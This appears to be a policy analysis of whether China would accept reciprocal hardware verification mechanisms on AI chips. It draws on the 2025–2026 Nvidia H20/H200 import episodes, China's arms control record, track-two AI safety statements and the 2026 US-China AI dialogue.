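About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November, waiting for Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If the estimate of Chinese output was about right, that is more than Chinese factories would make in a year. Chinese companies want the chips. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with US export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The reluctance comes from the government, and it hurts China's own AI developers.

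### Security fear or pretext

One reading is that Beijing really feared a backdoor. The Ministry of State Security issued its warning about foreign hardware in general ten days before the summons. The notices about the H20 were firmest on government and security work, where a backdoor would do the most harm. Chinese officials also had reason to worry even without finding a backdoor, because a bill before Congress would have required tracking on later shipments. The United States had acted on a similar suspicion when it banned Huawei's routers in 2019.

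The other reading is that security was a pretext for protecting Chinese chipmakers and gaining leverage over Washington. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, notes that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after the H20's return. Nvidia had also just ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC, and it had been under a Chinese antitrust investigation since December 2024. The CCTV-linked account complained that the H20 was outdated, which is unrelated to backdoors. In July 2026, while Congress was advancing the Chip Security Act, Beijing slightly loosened its limits on Nvidia's chips. If Beijing's main worry had been American tracking, it would more likely have tightened them.

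Even a university known for defence research may have bought H200 chips. In Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson is asked about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University had obtained several, and says she is not aware of the case.

Industrial policy probably explains more of Beijing's conduct than fear of American chips does. If officials were convinced that Washington could control Nvidia's chips, they would hardly let the country's leading AI companies train models on them, even 10,000 chips at a time. But fear may still have played a part, since letting private companies buy small numbers while keeping foreign chips out of state projects is a sensible way to handle an unproven risk. The two motives are hard to tell apart because both lead to a policy of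 buying Chinese chips.

If Beijing mainly fears hidden foreign access, a reciprocal mechanism with an open design, built into chips that China makes itself, should remove much of the objection. But even a mechanism that worked exactly as published would reveal something to a rival about China's computing power, and a report showing only that China was "within the limit" would still depend on a register of the chips it covers. Chinese security officials could also object to the mechanism's purpose, even if they trusted the device completely.

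If the talk of backdoors was mostly a pretext, the H20 episode is poor evidence of what Beijing thinks about on-chip mechanisms. Beijing might then accept them in exchange for concessions such as tariff relief or access to technology. But it would resist anything that held back Chinese chipmakers, such as foreign inspectors in their factories, and it might withdraw its consent to gain leverage in the next trade dispute. Washington could get some evidence of whether security or leverage matters more to Beijing by offering a design that Chinese engineers could take apart. Chinese officials would probably ask technical questions about the design if they were worried about security, and ask for other concessions if they wanted leverage.

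### Reactions to the American rules of 2026

Chinese officials' responses this year have been angry but not very specific. In July, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, responded to the plan to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the defence bill. In remarks that Chow quotes, Liu rejected "inserting negative content about China" and told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. Liu did not mention location verification, so the statement is weak evidence of how Beijing views the tracking provisions.

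China's reaction to the US Commerce Department's rule of 16 November is more informative. Until then, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's best chips in data centres abroad. The rule aims to stop this and requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" but also asked for consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen within days, and a truce on tariffs was due to end in January, so both the threat and the request were probably part of the bargaining.

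Xinhua's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, calling the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Long-arm jurisdiction is Beijing's usual term for the United States applying its own laws to conduct in other countries. A tracker that Congress required on chips in Chinese data centres would fit the description well. A mechanism under a treaty that China had signed would not, at least in law, because its authority would come from China's consent. But if the treaty let Washington refuse to renew the operating licence on a Chinese chip, Beijing might see little practical difference between the treaty and the coercion it complains about now.

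### What self-reliance changes

Sceptics often treat China's chip drive as decisive, because once China makes its own chips, it has no need to accept anyone's conditions. They are right about unilateral mechanisms, which another country cannot impose on Chinese-made chips. In March 2026 Global Times published an analyst's claim that Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional" for China. The export figures suggest that this was premature for training, but Beijing clearly wants it to become true.

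The inference is much weaker for a reciprocal mechanism. Self-reliance means China could refuse, but it also removes one of the main reasons to refuse, which is the fear that Nvidia has hidden something in the silicon. Chinese engineers would control the design of a Huawei chip and install the keys, so they would only need to examine whatever parts the agreement added.

The stronger argument for refusal is that China may not want what it would get in return. Baker and colleagues suggested that Washington could relax its chip bans in exchange for verification. But Beijing is already turning away chips that Washington has agreed to sell, even as Chinese companies pay triple for them on the unofficial market. Permission to buy more is evidently worth less to the Chinese government than proponents of such a bargain have hoped. Access to advanced chipmaking equipment would probably be worth more,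 because it would speed up self-reliance. But Washington would find that much harder to offer, and the bills that the embassy protested in July would restrict such equipment further.

China may also become less willing to consent over time. In the model by Petrie and colleagues, the side that thinks it is behind has more reason to stay in an agreement. China is currently short of computing power, and Tang and Tran expect it to use imported H200s temporarily while its own production grows. If its drive for self-reliance succeeds, Beijing will have less to gain from a limit that also binds American developers. But the shared dangers that might motivate an agreement do not depend on who makes the chips, and a more confident government might find it easier to accept checks. Self-reliance could therefore make China either less or more willing to agree.

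### Monitoring at home

Beijing already collects much information about its companies' computing power. Companies that want H200s must tell officials how many they need and why. Officials have also told them to reserve the H200s for training and to prefer Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). To enforce the rule on state-funded data centres, regulators have to know which projects contain foreign chips and how far along construction is.

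None of these administrative controls requires a feature in the chip, but they suggest that Beijing has no objection in principle to the state overseeing AI chips. It could go further and require Huawei to build in attestation that reports to a Chinese regulator. That would give the Chinese government more information without giving anything to a rival, whereas foreign verification would give some of that information to the United States. A government can strongly want domestic attestation and still reject foreign verification, and the more complete its own records are, the more it would reveal by sharing them.

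American inspectors could not rely on a Chinese register alone either, because the government they were checking would have compiled it. A domestic mechanism might still make an agreement easier to carry out, because Chinese chips would already have the necessary hardware and Chinese engineers would know how to run it. Much would depend on whether the design was open. If it were secret, American inspectors would have to trust signatures from a device they could not examine, which is what the CAC objected to in the H20.

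## What China's arms control record and AI talks show

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia suggests how it responds to checks that Washington controls. Arms control treaties are a closer comparison for a reciprocal mechanism, because each one required China to decide what foreigners could verify on its territory. A common reading is that China accepts multilateral inspection under equal rules but rejects bilateral scrutiny when its arsenal is smaller than its rival's, and the main cases fit this fairly well.

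| Agreement | What outsiders check in China | Same duties for all? | Was China the weaker party? | What China resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical plants, former weapons sites, munitions that Japan abandoned | Yes | Hardly relevant, as it declared no stockpile | Easy use of "challenge" inspections |
| Additional Protocol on nuclear safeguards | Mainly reports on nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons | No, the nuclear powers owe less | Yes, but its weapons were exempt | A general right to search for hidden nuclear work |
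| Nuclear test ban | Tremors, sound waves and airborne particles | Yes | Yes | Easy approval of on-site inspections, and requests based on foreign intelligence |
| Nuclear talks with the US and Russia | Nothing | Never settled | Yes, by far | Taking part |

### Inspections China accepted

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit declared chemical plants, including private ones, sometimes at 48 hours' notice. China has a huge chemical industry and has hosted hundreds of these visits, which exposed no arsenal. It declared a past weapons programme but no remaining stockpile, while the United States declared about 28,000 tonnes of chemical agents and Russia about 40,000. China also benefits from the convention because it obliges Japan to destroy the chemical munitions its army left in China before 1945.

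Chinese negotiators were warier of challenge inspections, which any member can request at any site in another member's territory. They feared that rivals would use these inspections to spy. The convention lets the inspected country protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment and logging off computers. No member has requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how China would handle one.

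In 1993, the year China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually allowed a search in a Saudi port, with American experts present, and the searchers found none. The episode probably hardened China's distrust of inspections based on American intelligence.

The Additional Protocol gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information and access than its ordinary safeguards do, which helps inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work in countries without nuclear weapons. In 2002, China became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring a version into force. Its demands on China are light, mainly requiring reports on nuclear trade and cooperation with countries without nuclear weapons. A separate voluntary agreement lets the IAEA inspect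 civilian plants that China offers. Around 2017, China stopped sending the agency voluntary figures on its civilian plutonium, which suggests that countries can easily withdraw voluntary transparency.

China gave up more when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. It had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so an equal ban favoured the United States, which had already learned more from testing. But China had completed its last test series two months earlier. In his 2008 book *Social States*, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues that China's concern for its international image helped outweigh the military disadvantage.

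During the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty negotiations, China wanted any on-site inspection to require approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member executive council, or 34 votes. The United States wanted inspections to be easier to start. They settled on 30 votes, four more than a simple majority. China also opposed inspection requests based on a country's own intelligence. The final text allows evidence from national satellites and sensors if it is gathered in line with international law, a condition usually read as excluding spying.

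Neither China nor the United States has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so no on-site inspections can take place. The treaty's monitoring network is operating nonetheless, and the treaty assigns 11 of its stations and a laboratory to China. The treaty organisation certified the first of these only in December 2016, 20 years after China signed.

These stations are probably the closest precedent for attestation on a Chinese chip. Equipment on Chinese soil signs its readings cryptographically, so tampering can be detected, and sends them to Vienna, where every member can use them. But China runs the stations itself, and they record tremors and particles rather than what happens inside a weapons laboratory. A chip that reported on training runs would monitor the activity a government wants to protect much more directly.

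### The nuclear talks China refused

In 2019 and 2020, the first Trump administration pressed China to join nuclear talks with Russia. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, replied that China would gladly take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that at the start of 2025 China had about 600 warheads and the United States had about 3,700 in its military stockpile. Equal percentage cuts would preserve that ratio, while an equal ceiling would require the United States to give up around 3,100 warheads or let China build more.

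Secrecy also protects a small nuclear force, because an attacker who doesn't know where all the missiles are cannot be sure of destroying them. Inspection would therefore hurt China more than it would hurt the United States, even under identical rules.

Beijing held bilateral arms control talks with Washington in November 2023, but suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, the Chinese government again asked the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep, verifiable cuts first, but gave no figures for its own warheads. Beijing can evidently support verifying other countries' cuts without offering comparable access to its own forces.

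### Exceptions to the pattern

China has also accepted checks by individual rivals. A 1997 treaty with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan limits troops and weapons within 100 km of their shared borders and provides for inspections. The four former Soviet states act as one side, so the treaty works much like a bilateral agreement. Both sides took on equal duties, and China wasn't clearly the weaker one on that border.

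Beijing has even accepted one-sided American checks when its companies had enough to gain. A 2004 understanding lets US export control officers visit Chinese companies to see how they use American goods. China's commerce ministry arranges and attends the visits. Many visits stalled until October 2022, when Washington said it would tighten restrictions on companies it could not check by set deadlines. Visits resumed, and within roughly two months Washington had cleared about two dozen Chinese companies. Also in 2022, China let American regulators examine the audit records of Chinese companies listed in New York, which otherwise faced expulsion from US exchanges.

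The number of countries involved therefore seems to matter less than what the inspectors see and what China gets in return. Those American visits dealt with particular companies, protected valuable trade, and revealed little about China's total military or technological strength. That bargain would be harder to repeat for a Huawei chip, especially now that Beijing is turning away many of the American chips it could buy.

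The United States has protected its own secrets in much the same way. The Senate rejected the test ban in 1999. The American law implementing the chemical convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. The United States also brought its own Additional Protocol into force with a national security exclusion. It did accept up to 18 inspections a year under New START, a nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, but that treaty was with Russia, a rival of similar strength. The Soviet Union rejected on-site inspection as espionage for decades before accepting it in 1987, so a country that has long refused inspections can change its position.

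AI chips resemble chemical plants in that private companies own most of them and use them mainly for civilian work. Managed access, such as letting a site hide unrelated equipment from inspectors, could work quite well for AI chips too. But an inspector at a chemical plant looks for a banned activity, whereas a treaty limiting AI training would also make the amount of legal activity sensitive.

In that respect the chips look more like warheads. China has far fewer AI chips than the United States, and an honest count would show how far behind it is. The military argument for secrecy is weaker for chips, though, because knowing where a data centre is gives an attacker less of an advantage than knowing where every missile is, and satellites can already find the largest sites. Beijing probably has stronger reasons to conceal its suppliers, its smuggled chips and the progress of its factories.

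The test ban suggests that China might accept an equal limit even while it is behind. This fits the model by Petrie and colleagues, but the nuclear record adds two conditions. Beijing must be able to tolerate what inspectors learn, and it must have enough capability before the limit takes effect. A cap on AI training would therefore be more attractive to Beijing if it came after Chinese developers had reached a level of capability they found acceptable.

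### What Chinese scientists have endorsed

Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are track-two talks, in which Chinese and Western researchers meet without formally representing their governments. Chinese scholars who have signed IDAIS statements include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu; and Xue Lan, who has chaired a government expert committee on AI governance.

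IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the Beijing meeting in March 2024, proposed limits on dangerous AI behaviour, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. It called on governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds within their own borders. It also called for international agreements with enforcement mechanisms, but did not name on-chip mechanisms.

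IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which senior Chinese scientists signed in Venice that September, calls for research into ways of checking developers' safety claims and, later, claims made by other states. It lists hardware-enabled mechanisms on AI chips as one possible method, along with independent audits and software records. This is the clearest support for the idea from senior Chinese scientists, but it is only one example in a list of research options. The statement does not cover who would control a device on a Huawei chip or whether Americans could read its reports.

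Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes an international body that would set standards and use verification to enforce each country's domestic safety rules, with market access as one possible incentive. Such a body could start by comparing documents and test results, and it might not need foreign access to chips.

The Shanghai statement of July 2025 calls for red lines that outsiders can verify and for a body in which national safety authorities would work on common methods. Its examples are disclosure requirements and standard tests, not hardware. An undated list of meetings in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* includes none after Shanghai. The Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi supports a separate open letter, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. Governments are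 very unlikely to meet that deadline.

Other track-two talks have involved people close to government. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has helped lead a dialogue on AI and security between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019. Researchers from American AI companies also met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023, reportedly with both governments' knowledge. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a principle that needed no inspectors. Track-two experts had already discussed the subject and may have influenced officials, though the agreement doesn't prove that they did.

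At a Brookings event in October 2026, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan said official talks with "buy-in from Beijing" were important. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he suggested starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework for now because views of the risks differ and data is lacking. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favoured technical exchanges that require no binding restraint. Chan's and Sheehan's proposals are more modest than the Venice statement and probably closer to what officials would accept.

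Beijing does not appear to have said publicly whether it would accept a reciprocal mechanism on Chinese chips. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government called for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. Chinese regulators could do all of that themselves, and the text does not commit China to foreign inspection.

### The official talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* notes. Trade negotiators took charge of the talks. According to an analysis from Fudan University, this was likely to steer them towards export controls and the governance of models. Putting trade negotiators in charge could make a bargain easier, since the same officials can discuss chip sales and safety, but it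 also means the next trade dispute could disrupt any safety agreement.

The first exchange took place in New York on 20 September, during economic talks led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence. China's commerce ministry later confirmed that the discussion was the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

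During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, Trump said of AI policy, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

The two governments then published nearly matching commitments, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both promised a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", while the Chinese government said "in November". The White House also called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text used "AI".

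The difference in names hardly matters for a dialogue, but a verification agreement would need much more precise wording, including shared definitions of an AI chip, a training run and a breach. Neither text mentions verification, inspections or chips in its AI provisions. Berkowitz points out that it was also unclear which incidents would require a call and what each side would have to tell the other. A government can use such a channel without letting anyone verify what it says.

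Bessent described a somewhat fuller agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This agenda item is the closest to on-chip verification. If each government began to rely on the other's test results, it would want proof that developers later ran the same model that was tested, which attestation could in principle provide. But exchanging test methods does not commit either side to that step.

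Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate expert session, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange went beyond the leaders' conversation. Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention verification.

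Trump told NBC that the United States and China had agreed on the value of "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also quotes him as opposing strong regulation of AI. Beijing therefore has little reason to expect that Washington would put American chips under a reciprocal mechanism.

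A day later, Bessent claimed more specifically that the leaders had agreed AI should not launch major military actions without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting contains only Xi's broader remark about human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. On-chip mechanisms would help little with such an understanding, because a record of what a chip computed cannot show whether an officer really made the decision.

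The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but the US government has not publicly proposed testing a verification device on both countries' chips.
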